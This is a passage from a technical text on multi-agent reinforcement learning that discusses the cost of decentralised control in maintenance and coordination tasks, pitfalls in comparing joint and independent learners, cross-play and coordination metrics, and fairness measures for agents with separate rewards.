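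| Task | Steps | Best separate value | Best central value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 1.0% |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 1.3% |
| Mars rovers | 6 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 7.2% |
| Medical evacuation | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 0.5% |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.62 | 50.6% |
| Medical evacuation | 8 | 8.03 | 10.88 | 26.2% |
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 60.51 | 74.9% |

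In Dec-Tiger, two agents must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, and each hears only its own unreliable clues. Pooling the agents' observations helps a great deal in this problem but very little in the firefighting problem.

Shrinking a task too far can hide the loss from separate control. In the evacuation task, where aircraft and boats carry patients to hospital, separate control loses almost nothing over six steps but half over seven, probably because a coordinated team can finish another evacuation with the extra step and separate agents can't. The loss is therefore worth measuring at several task sizes and lengths.

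For longer tasks, *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A* (2024) gives a way to estimate $C^*_{\text{sep}}$. Its algorithms find good separate policies and an upper limit on the value any separate policy could achieve. In box pushing with up to 100 steps, the value of the policies found and the upper limit were within 1% of each other.

### A maintenance system with four components

Bhustali and colleagues measured the loss from acting separately in the four-component maintenance system from the joint Q-learning example, where they also trained methods that give each component its own agent. The system works as long as at least $k$ of the four components work, so there is no redundancy when $k = 4$, and any single component is enough when $k = 1$.

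At each step, an undamaged component has an 18% to 28% chance of becoming damaged, and a damaged one has a 13% to 22% chance of failing. Repairs cost 50, 30, 80 and 90 for the four components, and inspections cost between 3 and 8. Intervening also incurs a mobilisation cost of 4, which gives agents a reason to work at the same time. The team pays 750 times the probability that the system has failed. Future costs have a discount factor of 0.8.

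Inspections are sometimes wrong, so a decentralised agent acts on the probabilities that its own component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. A controller acts on these probabilities for all four components. The reference is SARSOP, a planner that is given the system's exact probabilities and costs and computes mainly for the situations that good policies are likely to reach.

Bhustali and colleagues trained nine algorithms with ten seeds each for every value of $k$. They saved 11 checkpoints per run, tested each with 100,000 simulations, and kept the best. They also tuned a set of maintenance rules by searching over how often to inspect, how many components to inspect and how much damage should trigger a repair.

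The table gives the percentage by which the cost of each method's best run exceeded the planner's. As in the Climb Game, the joint Q-network and JAC choose joint actions, while DCMAC shares only information. IACC is an actor-critic method with a central critic, and IAC is an actor-critic method with a local one.

| Method | $k = 4$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Q-network | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
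| JAC | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| DCMAC | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| IACC | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| MAPPO | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| QMIX | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| VDN | −0.1 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 15.4 |
| IAC | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 14.9 |
| IPPO | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| Tuned rules | 22.1 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 39.2 |
| *Planner's cost* | *747.54* | *303.93* | *138.59* | *50.41* |

The mean gap for the seven methods from DCMAC to IPPO rises from 0.3% when the system needs all four components ($k = 4$) to 10.3% when it needs only one ($k = 1$). DCMAC differs from the others because its agents use everyone's information at run time, and excluding it raises the mean gap with $k = 1$ to 10.9%. The smallest gap for a decentralised method with $k = 1$ is IACC's 6.3%. VDN's gap of −0.1% with $k = 4$ is within the sampling error of the simulations.

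### Reading the gaps

The percentages rise partly because the denominator falls, since a system that needs only one working component is far cheaper to run. In cost units, the mean gap is 2.0 with $k = 4$, 6.6 with $k = 3$, 7.8 with $k = 2$ and 5.2 with $k = 1$. Redundancy still makes separate control more expensive, but the loss in money is largest with two spare components, not three. Both measures are useful to a designer, because any fixed running cost included in $C^*$ lowers the percentage without changing the loss.

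The gain from installing a learned controller also differs from the planner's advantage. The best joint Q-network cost about 5% less than the best decentralised policy with $k = 1$, and about 2% less with $k = 2$. With $k = 3$, both joint learners did slightly worse than QMIX and VDN, which suggests that the difficulty of learning 81 joint actions outweighed any benefit from choosing jointly.

These figures also come from the best of ten runs. With $k = 1$, the median runs of the same seven methods averaged about 16% above the planner, compared with 10.3% for their best runs. IACC's median was 10% and MAPPO's was 13%, and two of IAC's ten runs cost more than four times as much as the planner's policy. The joint Q-network varied much less, with all ten runs between 0.8% and 1.7% above the planner. Best-run figures suit a designer who can train ten systems and deploy one of them, but the median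 is a better guide for a single training run.

Bhustali and colleagues did not compute the best possible separate policy, so they could not distinguish the loss caused by limits on information and control from the loss caused by imperfect learning. But their results put an upper bound on the first. IACC's best agents had a cost of 53.58 with $k = 1$, and the best separate policy's cost can be no higher, so limits on information and control explain at most 6.3 percentage points of the gap to the planner's policy. At least 9 of VDN's 15.4 points must therefore come from imperfect learning. As in the Climb Game, DCMAC's network could express the best joint policy, so its entire gap also comes from imperfect learning.

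The reference policy may not be optimal, because SARSOP reached its 48-hour limit before proving that it was. With $k = 1$, SARSOP's policy achieved a cost of 50.41, and its lower bound on the cost was 43.67. If the true optimum were at that bound, IACC's cost would be about 23% above the optimum, rather than the 6.3% measured against SARSOP's policy. The joint Q-network and JAC, which use different methods from SARSOP, both came within 1% of its policy's cost. This suggests that SARSOP's policy is close to optimal but doesn't prove it.

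The simulations also stopped after 20 steps, although later costs carried about 1.2% of the total weight. The omitted costs could matter for gaps as small as 0.3%, since one policy may leave the components in worse condition than another. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) corrects for stopping early by adding the optimal cost of continuing from the final state.

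### Why redundancy makes coordination harder

Bhustali and colleagues explain part of the pattern with a game in which two components have both failed. Each agent either repairs its component or does nothing. The table uses the repair costs of components 1 and 2, which are 50 and 30, and a failure cost of 240, three times their total:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Cost if one component is enough | Cost if both must work |
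|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 240 | 240 |
| Waits | Repairs | 30 | 270 |
| Repairs | Waits | 50 | 290 |
| Repairs | Repairs | 80 | 80 |

If both components must work, both agents should repair. If one is enough, only agent 2 should repair, so the agents have to agree on which one does it.

VDN cannot distinguish the two systems. If training samples all four outcomes equally, agent 1 learns that repairing saves 70 on average and agent 2 learns that it saves 90. These averages are the same for both systems, so both agents always repair. Repairing both components is the best plan when both must work, but it costs 80 instead of 30 when one is enough. QMIX cannot represent these costs exactly either, for the same reason as in the earlier example where the job needed only one of two robots. Bhustali and colleagues conclude that QMIX cannot represent the best joint action here, but their proof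 does not establish this. QMIX could still pick the right pair of actions by ranking waiting first for agent 1, although some of its other values would then be wrong.

In this one-shot game, a standing rule that agent 2 does the repairs would solve the problem. In the longer task, the right division of work depends on conditions an agent can't see. Suppose components 3 and 4 have failed, $k = 1$, and agent 1 thinks its own component has a 20% chance of having failed. If component 2 has a 5% chance of having failed, the chance of system failure is 1%, and the expected loss in that step is 7.5. If component 2's chance is 50%, the chance of system failure is 10%, and the expected loss is 75. Over a single step, a repair costing 50 is worthwhile only in the second case, but agent 1 has the same 20% estimate in both.

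With $k = 4$, agent 1 needs its partner's information much less. If the other three components each have a 5% chance of having failed, removing the risk from component 1 saves about 129. If component 2's chance rises to 50%, the saving falls to about 68. Repairing component 1 is worthwhile in both cases, so agent 1 can decide from its own reading.

Spare capacity is therefore a warning sign that a designer can look for before training. It isn't the only one, since the box-pushing robots can lose 40% even though their task needs both of them.

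### What the agents learned to do

With $k = 1$, the planner and the successful joint learners maintain components 1 and 2, which are the cheapest to repair, and let components 3 and 4 fail. They use inspections to decide when each repair is due. Most of the decentralised methods also learned to abandon components 3 and 4, and differed mainly in how they maintained components 1 and 2.

IACC's best agents make no inspections. Agents 1 and 2 each repair every five steps, and agent 2 starts three steps before agent 1, so their repairs never coincide. Neither agent has a clock, but without inspections, an agent's estimate of its component's condition worsens by the same amount after every repair, so the agent can use the estimate to determine when five steps have passed. The agents have in effect learned a fixed timetable, which costs 6.3% more than the planner's policy of responding to inspection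 results.

MAPPO and IPPO learned to inspect components and repair them based on the results, but neither did better than the timetable. DCMAC's best run maintained only component 2, despite having information about all four components. Four of JAC's ten runs cost almost the same as DCMAC's, and the worst of them also maintained only component 2. Choosing actions jointly therefore made it possible to find the better plan but did not guarantee it.

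Bhustali and colleagues also broke down the extra costs and found no single cause. Some policies repaired too often or incurred too many mobilisation costs, while others timed their work badly or accepted too much risk. The price covers only the team's total, so it does not show how any loss falls on agents with interests of their own.

### Checks with other systems and the limits of size

Bhustali and colleagues tested whether the pattern depended on the chosen costs by halving the failure penalty and removing the mobilisation cost in the four-component system. They also tried systems with two and three components. The gap again tended to grow with redundancy. They had tuned all their own algorithms on the system with $k = 3$, which might have put the methods at a disadvantage on other systems, but they saw the same trend when they retrained QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO using a standard software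 library and its default settings.

All of these systems are small, and the planner could handle at most four components. The results therefore can't show whether the loss from acting separately keeps growing in a system with 50 components. More agents could make it harder to agree on who does the work, but each agent's mistakes could also matter less if plenty of others can cover for it. An optimal controller isn't realistic at that size either, since a joint Q-network would need $3^{50}$ outputs. The practical choice would be between separate agents and an approximate controller, whose losses are unknown.

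Studies of large systems usually don't measure how much is lost by acting separately. *IMP-MARL* (Leroy et al., 2023) tested maintenance tasks with up to 100 agents and compared the learned policies with expert rules. CTDE methods scaled better than fully central or fully independent ones and beat the rules in most environments. These results rank the methods but don't show how much any of them loses, because there was no optimum to compare against.

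In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) start from an optimal value function and work backwards to a system in which it is optimal. This gives an exact reference without having to solve the task. However, their systems have a single controller, so the information and actions would still have to be divided among agents before the systems could be used to measure the loss from acting separately.

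### Gains over weak baselines

The maintenance results show that comparing a method with rules can be misleading. VDN's best run costs 17% less than the tuned rules with $k = 1$ and 18% less with $k = 4$. However, it costs 15.4% more than the planner with $k = 1$ and is practically optimal with $k = 4$. The rules are especially weak with $k = 1$ because they have no setting for abandoning the expensive components, so a method can beat them easily and still coordinate badly.

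An earlier study of five components, *Assessing the Optimality of Decentralized Inspection and Maintenance Policies* (Bhustali and Andriotis, 2025), had only rules as a baseline. When one working component was enough, the rules cost 1,486 because they repaired every component that failed. JAC's best run cost 366, a saving of 75%, but this was far from optimal, since the best agents trained with a central critic cost only 286. If JAC had been the reference, the price of decentralization would have been −22%, which is impossible when the reference is a true optimum. On average, however, JAC did better, with a mean cost of 372 over its ten runs, compared with 13,311 for the central-critic method.

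For this reason, a learned controller is a poor substitute for a planner. *MARLEM* (2026), a simulator of local energy markets, uses a centrally trained and executed policy as its benchmark for decentralised methods. The gap between them helps in choosing between those particular systems, but it understates the loss from acting separately whenever the controller has learned badly. In *Planning or Learning* (2026), a study of maintenance for several assets, a deep Q-network consistently learned to do no maintenance at all, because its discount factor gave too little weight to failures far in the future. Planning and simple rules both avoided every failure, and planning cost much less than the rules, although it took far longer to compute.

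If no planner can solve even a reduced version of the task, several baselines are better than one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends baselines ranging from engineering rules through classical optimisation and simple learning methods to strong modern algorithms, each tuned as carefully as the new method. For a team of agents, these should include independent learners trained on the team reward and at least one controller that chooses joint actions. The lowest cost that any baseline achieves is an upper bound on the optimal cost, so the method's loss relative to the optimum is at least the gap between its cost and that baseline's.

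## Checking that a joint learner has learned to coordinate

In some experiments, teams with a global Q-network do clearly worse than independent learners, even though a controller could always copy what separate agents do. When a joint learner wins or loses a comparison, a designer also has to check whether coordination affected the result.

### How a joint learner can lose

With two agents and five actions each, a joint learner must estimate 25 values in every situation, while each independent learner estimates five. The joint learner's convergence guarantee also assumes unlimited trials of all 25 action pairs.

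Which method performs better can depend on the training budget. In *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?* (2025), de Kock, Pretorius and Shock compared a central PPO controller with independent PPO learners on games similar to the Climb Game, with up to seven agents and eight actions each. As the budget grew from 1 million to 200 million steps, the controller overtook the independent learners. On larger warehouse and StarCraft tasks, however, it learned slowly and used far more memory. De Kock and colleagues conclude that central controllers are effective only at small scale.

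A joint learner may also act on initial values that it hasn't yet updated from experience. Suppose all values start at zero and every joint action in some state is worth between −40 and −10. Once the team tries a joint action, that action's value becomes negative, so the controller prefers one the team hasn't tried. It may need 25 visits to that state before its choice reflects experience, whereas an independent learner needs about five. Starting values that are too high usefully encourage exploration when states recur often, but if states rarely recur, the team spends most of its time on untested joint actions.

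The third cause is averaging. Some systems learn joint values but then have each agent choose alone, by averaging the values of each of its actions over everything its partner might do. This discards the information about which actions work well together, which is the reason for learning joint values. In the Climb Game, a learner with all nine values correct would still earn only 5 if it gave every partner action equal weight, less than the 7 that independent learners can reach.

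### Two predators and two prey

All three causes may be at work in a predator-prey experiment from *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026). Two predators chase two prey on a 5×5 or 8×8 grid. Each team uses either independent Q-learning or central Q-learning, which stores a value for each of the team's joint actions. Atif and colleagues trained all four pairings of methods for 200,000 episodes with ten random seeds. The learners use tables and see the whole grid, so neither a badly fitted neural network nor hidden information can explain the differences.

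Central Q-learning did worse in both roles on both grids, partly because of how the agents used the joint values. In one setting on the small grid, having agents act on the best joint action instead of averaging over their partners' actions cut the time to capture from 40.8 to 23.7 steps.

On the large grid, acting on the best joint action helped nowhere. In 80% to 94% of visits, the team had never tried the joint action with the highest estimated value. The size of the table makes this unsurprising:

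| | 5×5 grid | 8×8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Possible positions of four agents | 390,625 | 16.8 million |
| Values for one independent learner | 2.0 million | 83.9 million |
| Values for one central learner | 9.8 million | 419 million |

These are rough upper limits for agents with five actions each. They leave out stamina, which would add more states. At 40 steps per episode, 200,000 episodes provide 8 million steps. If spread evenly, those steps could fill most of the central table for the small grid, but less than 2% of the table for the large grid.

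The starting values probably made this worse. In the first version of the paper, all values start at zero and predators lose 5 points per step, so an untried action can easily look better than a tried one. Using a table removes only the errors a neural network would add. The entry for an action the team has never tried is still a guess, although that version described its value estimates as exact.

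### What the controls can rule out

The central learner trains on the sum of its team's rewards, while independent learners normally train on their own, so comparing them confounds reward with method, as described earlier. Atif and colleagues therefore included a control in which both kinds of learner train on the same shared reward. They also included a control with longer training, because the central learner has five times as many values to estimate and might only need more time.

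The small-grid improvement from 40.8 to 23.7 steps is between two ways of acting within central learning, so a difference in rewards between central and independent learners cannot explain it. On the large grid, more training can help only to a limited extent, since even ten times as many steps would be only 80 million. Atif and colleagues say that longer runs and other starting values are still needed to settle some cases.

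The rule for breaking ties between equally valued actions also mattered. In the predator-prey study, it reversed the ranking of the two methods in self-play, where both teams use the same method. Programs usually take the tied action listed first, according to *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). All values are equal in a state that a learner has never visited, so if "up" comes first in the list, the agent goes up every time, towards the top wall of a grid. A central learner has more untried entries and so probably meets more ties.

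Ten seeds give no protection against this kind of effect, because every run contains the same rule. The first version of the paper illustrates how consistent the seeds can be. It used only the large grid and 40,000 episodes, and gave these average episode lengths, where shorter is better for the predators:

| Predators | Prey | Equal speeds | Faster predators | Faster prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
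| Independent | Independent | 24.9 | 17.5 | 22.4 |
| Independent | Central | 113.2 | 71.4 | 96.4 |
| Central | Independent | 54.4 | 30.1 | 61.5 |
| Central | Central | 48.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |

At all three speeds, episodes were shorter when both teams learned independently than when both learned centrally. The p-value was 0.00195 each time, the smallest possible with ten pairs of runs, which means that independent learning had the shorter episodes in all ten pairs.

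The other rows are harder to reconcile with the later results, which found central learning worse for prey too. At equal speeds, central prey survived more than four times as long as independent prey against independent predators. Atif and colleagues first attributed this to a mismatch between the two teams' methods, but central prey may have learned to escape well. The loss for central predators facing independent prey appears in both versions, so it is the safer result.

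Two limits apply to the whole study. First, its learners store values in tables, so they cannot apply what they learn in one state to a similar one. A neural network can, so its estimates for untried actions may be more accurate than a table's, or more misleading. Second, the task doesn't require teamwork, because one predator can catch a prey alone. A central learner must still search all the joint actions but has little to gain from them. Atif and colleagues suggest testing a task in which a lone predator cannot succeed, like the box that takes two robots to push.

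### Testing against fixed opponents

In a competitive task, a short capture time can mean good predators or bad prey. Testing every method against opponents that move at random makes the results comparable. Random opponents also lead the team into states that its usual opponents never produce, which can reveal a policy that works only in familiar states.

Random opponents are easy to beat, so passing this test is only weak evidence of fine coordination. A designer can then save the trained opponents from every method and seed, and play each team against all of them. If central predators lose to every set of prey, the problem is with the predators. If they lose only to the prey trained alongside them, those prey may just be stronger.

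### Measuring and improving coverage

For a tabular learner, the designer can measure coverage by counting how often the team tries each joint action in each state during training. During evaluation, the designer then records how often the chosen joint action has a count of zero, as in the 80% to 94% figures above. This share should be weighted by how often the team visits each state, because untried actions in states it never reaches do no harm.

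A neural network rarely receives exactly the same state twice, so the counts need to group similar states, for example by the distance to the nearest prey and whether a partner is close. Another option is to compare the predicted value of each chosen joint action with the return that follows. Large overestimates concentrated in rarely visited groups suggest that the controller is choosing actions using value estimates based on too little data.

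Low coverage harms factorised methods in a different way. Zhang and colleagues use a game with three actions per agent, in which the team receives a reward of 8 if both agents choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX estimated the value of the best pair at −7.76 and the safe pairs at about 0. The usual explanation is that monotonic mixing cannot represent the game. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) calls the resulting drift towards locally good actions *relative overgeneralisation*. Zhang and colleagues show that sampling also contributes, because training weights each joint action's error by how often the team tries that action.

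An agent that learns averages values the first action at $20p - 12$ and either alternative at $-12p$, where $p$ is the probability that its partner takes the first action. The first action has the higher value only if $p$ exceeds 37.5%. A partner that explores uniformly takes it only 33% of the time, and takes it even less often once both agents prefer another action.

Their remedy gives each agent a second network that tracks the highest return seen after each action, and agents use it to pick exploratory actions. Here it would learn 8, 0 and 0, so exploring agents would try the first action together more often. Zhang and colleagues report higher returns and faster learning than plain VDN and QMIX in matrix games, a predator-prey task and StarCraft battles. The method is probably weaker when rewards are random, because the second network never lowers an estimate, even one raised by a lucky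 result.

### Matching the implementations

A fair comparison gives the learners the same reward, inputs, network size, starting values, learning rate, exploration schedule and tie-breaking rule. If one of these can't be the same, the designer can vary it and check whether the ranking holds.

Independent and joint learners explore differently even with the same $\varepsilon$, because independent learners randomise separately. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at least one of two independent learners acts randomly in 19% of steps, compared with 10% for a joint learner. The first version of the predator-prey paper scored its teams during training, while $\varepsilon$ was 0.1, so the scores mixed the learned behaviour with two different patterns of random moves. Turning exploration off during evaluation avoids this mixing.

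An evaluation should also state how the learner chooses actions. The same version describes central learners that take the best joint action in training but use partner averages at run time. These two rules create different systems, and the gain on the small grid shows that the difference can be large.

### Swapping partners

Agents that act separately may have learned to coordinate only with the partners they trained with. To check this, a designer trains several teams with different random seeds, then mixes their members into new teams. The score with the original partners is called the self-play score, and the score with new partners is called the cross-play score.

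Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, ran this test on Overcooked, the soup-making game, with ten PPO runs per kitchen layout. In two layouts the gap between self-play and cross-play was at most 2 points. In the other three it was much larger:

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Gap after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
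| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

The last column tests whether the agents had incompatible habits or had just never seen the situations that new partners created. Gessler and colleagues let separately trained agents play together, saved every tenth state, and started further training from those states. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so the teams could not agree on shared habits.

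Cross-play scores rose sharply, to 198, 193 and 140. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the problem in this game. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, but less so for Coordination Ring, where both scores rose but 60% of the original gap remained. Wider coverage alone was not enough in their new version of the game, which adds hidden information and random events.

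In a toy game from the same paper, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses a button, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice uses. Bobs trained with one Alice still failed with another, because they had only learned about the bulbs their own partner lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

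A team can coordinate well and still get a bad cross-play score. Two delivery robots that always meet at the north dock coordinate perfectly, and so do two that always meet at the south dock, but a mixed pair will miss each other. This mismatch may not matter if the trained team stays together, but it does when operators replace robots one at a time or people join the team.

A more gradual test leaves the partner in place but makes it less reliable. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the partner takes a fixed action, such as moving in one particular direction, with probability $\delta$, and otherwise follows its trained policy. Raising $\delta$ from zero shows how quickly performance falls. The study averages results over 200 trial runs at each value of $\delta$. The same test works for a global controller if one agent sometimes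 fails to carry out its instruction.

Changing an agent's partner can also expose free-riding, where the agent leaves the hard work to its partner. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) argues that such agents cannot adapt to new partners. The original team may score well because one member does all the work, and the weakness appears only when two free-riders are paired.

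### Measuring how agents depend on each other

A high team reward is weak evidence of coordination when one agent can finish the job alone. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measure dependence between teammates directly. They describe each action by what must be true before it and what it makes true. A pair of actions counts as an interdependence when one agent's action creates a condition that another agent's action needs, such as when one agent puts an onion on a counter and another picks it up.

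Some exchanges achieve nothing, such as passing the same onion back and forth. Biswas and colleagues therefore count an interdependence as constructive only if the object ends up as part of the goal and neither agent gets it back in a state it had before. They paired leading Overcooked agents with people and with learned models of people. These teams often scored well with little constructive interdependence, and the agents often failed to respond when a partner tried to cooperate. A person can make up for an idle agent, so the idleness doesn't show in the team's score.

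More interdependence isn't always better, since carrying an onion across the kitchen may be quicker than handing it over. The measure is most useful for tasks that a single agent can complete, such as the predator-prey task. When every success requires two agents, the reward already provides much of the same information.

### Process-aware evaluation

*Coordination Matters* proposes measuring four aspects of teamwork alongside the return: whether agents interfere with each other, whether they complete shared tasks, how they divide the work, and how much time they waste. The designer chooses the exact measures because they depend on the task.

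In its main test environment, agents see the full state and choose jobs spread over a grid. If several agents choose the same job at once, the closest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. A *conflict* is a job that more than one agent chose, and *forced idling* is the number of agents that lose a turn per decision opportunity. Two other measures are the number of different jobs the agents take on and the number of jobs they finish per step.

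The comparison includes a fully central deep Q-network with one output per joint action, but only on the three smallest tasks. With three agents and 12 jobs it already needs 3,375 outputs, and five agents would need 759,375. The table gives results for those three tasks, averaged over five seeds. Each cell shows the return, followed by forced idling:

| Method | 6 jobs, 5×3 grid | 6 jobs, 10×6 grid | 12 jobs, 10×6 grid |
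|---|---|---|---|
| Central deep Q-network | 215.1 / 0.09 | 199.9 / 0.08 | 504.2 / 0.13 |
| Factorised central Q-network | 215.0 / 0.16 | 199.9 / 0.20 | 499.7 / 0.15 |
| VDN | 214.6 / 0.07 | 199.8 / 0.11 | 499.1 / 0.17 |
| QMIX | 215.1 / 0.06 | 199.6 / 0.10 | 502.1 / 0.15 |
| Independent Q-learning | 211.7 / 0.34 | 195.5 / 0.41 | 496.3 / 0.27 |
| IPPO | 214.9 / 0.04 | 199.6 / 0.14 | 512.9 / 0.17 |

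Here the central Q-network beats independent Q-learning on every task, the opposite of the predator-prey result. Its return is only about 2% higher, but its agents lose between a fifth and a half as many turns. This task penalises agents for making the same choice, so there is more to gain from choosing jointly. It is also small enough for the network to try many combinations of choices.

Methods without joint choice can also get these results. VDN and QMIX had similar returns and amounts of idling on the two tasks with six jobs, and IPPO, which learns independently, had the higher return with 12 jobs. As in the vehicle benchmark, the learning method can matter more than whether the values are joint. The central Q-networks also used different code from the other methods, so the comparison is not fully matched.

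The study compared pairs of methods 276 times across all nine tasks. In 121 of those comparisons, the two methods' returns were within 1% of each other. Of those 121, forced idling differed at least twofold in 38 and conflicts did in 31. But some of these ratios compare small numbers. A rise from 0.04 to 0.09 more than doubles forced idling but adds only one lost turn in every 20 decision opportunities.

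These differences barely affect return because a lost turn lowers it only slightly. Each agent loses one point per step without a completed job, while completing a job early in the episode earns about 30. If the reward includes everything the owner cares about, the extra conflicts are almost harmless. They matter more if the reward leaves out a real cost, such as fuel for a second vehicle.

Even a perfect controller can't always avoid conflicts. Free agents have to choose a job while any remain, so two free agents must collide when only one job is left. A planner's conflict count on a small task would be a better target than zero.

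MAPPO and IPPO have the same return and coordination measures, to every printed digit, on seven of the nine tasks. Both methods see the full state, so runs from the same seeds might have coincided, or the same results may have been entered twice. Either way, these seven tasks don't provide separate evidence about the value of a central critic.

The study retrained three methods with a penalty for each agent that lost a turn, to test whether the reward caused the conflicts. Conflicts fell by 22.4% for the factorised central network, 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for independent Q-learning. The original return changed by less than 0.4% in each case. Independent Q-learning still had about three times as many conflicts as the factorised network, which suggests that its agents could not learn to avoid each other from the penalty alone.

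A team can also score well on measures of interference by doing very little. In one warehouse task with four robots, only 0.16% of MAPPO's attempted forward moves were blocked, against 2.3% for IPPO. But the MAPPO robots made 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the IPPO robots made 2.7. A low conflict count is therefore a good sign only if the team is also completing its tasks.

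## Finding which agents lose under global coordination

When agents have separate rewards, a controller that maximises their sum may raise the team total by helping one agent at another's expense. This can't happen when all agents receive the same reward, because whatever raises the total also raises each agent's return. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that this is why cooperative learning can have an unambiguous objective.

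### A higher total with one loser

Suppose a global Q-network controls agents A and B and trains on the sum of their rewards. It can choose plan X or plan Y. The first row shows what the agents earn if they learn independently:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Plan X | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Plan Y | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The network picks X because it has the highest total. The total rises from 7 to 11, but B's payoff falls from 3 to 1. To detect such losses, a designer can compare each agent's return with its outside payoff, which is what it would earn if the coordinator were absent and all agents learned independently. If $u_i$ is agent $i$'s return under coordination and $d_i$ is its outside payoff, the change is:

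$$\Delta_i = u_i - d_i$$

Compared with no coordination, A gains 6 and B loses 2 under X, while A gains 2 and B gains 1 under Y. Training a network only on the sum favours X even though B loses, because the total gain is 4 under X and 3 under Y.

### When agents can swap positions

Now suppose A and B are positions, and each agent is equally likely to get either one. Each agent then expects to earn $(10+1)/2 = 5.5$ under X, compared with 5 under Y and 3.5 without coordination. Before they know their positions, both agents would therefore prefer X to either alternative.

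The chances don't have to be equal. An agent that gets position A with probability $q$ expects $1 + 9q$ under X and $3 + q$ without coordination, so it gains if $q$ is above 25%.

Once the agents know their positions, the one in position B still earns 1 instead of 3. Repeating the draw makes an overall loss less likely but doesn't rule it out. Over ten draws, an agent ends up worse off than without coordination if it gets position A at most twice, which has a probability of 5.5%. Alternating positions strictly removes this risk. The agent that starts in position B then gains as long as it values a reward in the next round at more than a third of the same reward now.

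Rotation also requires agents that can do each other's jobs, such as two identical delivery robots that can swap routes. It wouldn't work for an upstream farm and a downstream one, because they can't swap places.

### Measuring the outside payoff

The comparison takes three steps:

1. Train independent learners on their own rewards, with several random seeds, and record each agent's average return.
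2. Run the coordinated system in the same environment and record what each agent earns, leaving out any rewards that were added or shared for training.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second for each agent and calculate a confidence interval.

The independent learners need as much tuning as the coordinated system. If they learn badly, the estimated payoffs without coordination will be too low, and coordination will seem to benefit everyone.

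Independent learners may also settle on different outcomes in different runs. In the delivery robot example, robot 1 earns 3 and robot 2 earns 2 at the north dock, and these payoffs are reversed at the south dock. If independent learners settle on each dock in half of the runs, each robot's outside payoff averages 2.5. A controller that always chooses the north dock gives robot 2 a payoff of 2, which is below its average but the same as it gets in half of the independent runs. Reporting the range of outside payoffs, here 2 to 3, makes this clear.

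Averaging the coordinated runs can hide losses too. If a controller gives one agent a return of 10 and the other 1, and the loser changes from one training run to the next, both may average 5.5. Yet each trained system has a loser for as long as it operates. Finding the largest loss within each run and then averaging those losses avoids this problem. With many agents, one will look worst partly by chance, so the designer should test that agent again on new episodes.

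The outside payoff assumes that coordination ends for everyone, but a smaller group might leave and coordinate among themselves. *A Game Theory-Reinforcement Learning (Gt-Rl) Method To Develop Optimal Operation Policies* (Madani and Hooshyar, 2014) uses reinforcement learning to estimate the gains from no, partial and full cooperation in a hypothetical system with three reservoirs and three operators. Those estimates can show whether two operators would do better without the third.

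### What inequality measures leave out

Inequality measures compare the agents with one another instead of with their outside payoffs. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, use several common ones. The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of agents' returns, $r_i$ and $r_j$:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |r_i - r_j|}{2N \sum_i r_i}$$

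It is 0 when all returns are equal and $1 - 1/N$ when one of $N$ agents gets everything, so its maximum is 0.5 for two agents and 0.75 for four. Jain's index runs in the opposite direction, from $1/N$ to 1:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i r_i^2}$$

A third measure, $\alpha$-fairness, takes both the size and the distribution of returns into account:

$$U_\alpha = \sum_i \frac{r_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad U_1 = \sum_i \log r_i$$

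This is the sum of the agents' returns when $\alpha = 0$, and it ranks outcomes by the geometric mean of those returns when $\alpha = 1$. As $\alpha$ grows, the ranking depends more on the lowest return. In the example with agents A and B, the preferred plan changes from X to Y at about $\alpha = 0.23$.

| Measure | No coordination | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Lowest return | 3 | 1 | 4 |
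| Geometric mean | 3.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Jain's index | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Largest loss from outside payoff | None | 2 (agent B) | None |

By both the Gini coefficient and Jain's index, no coordination is slightly fairer than Y, although both agents earn more under Y. These measures depend only on how the agents share the total, so payoffs of 1 and 1 get a perfect score. They also don't show which agent earns less, since payoffs of 10 and 1 score the same as 1 and 10.

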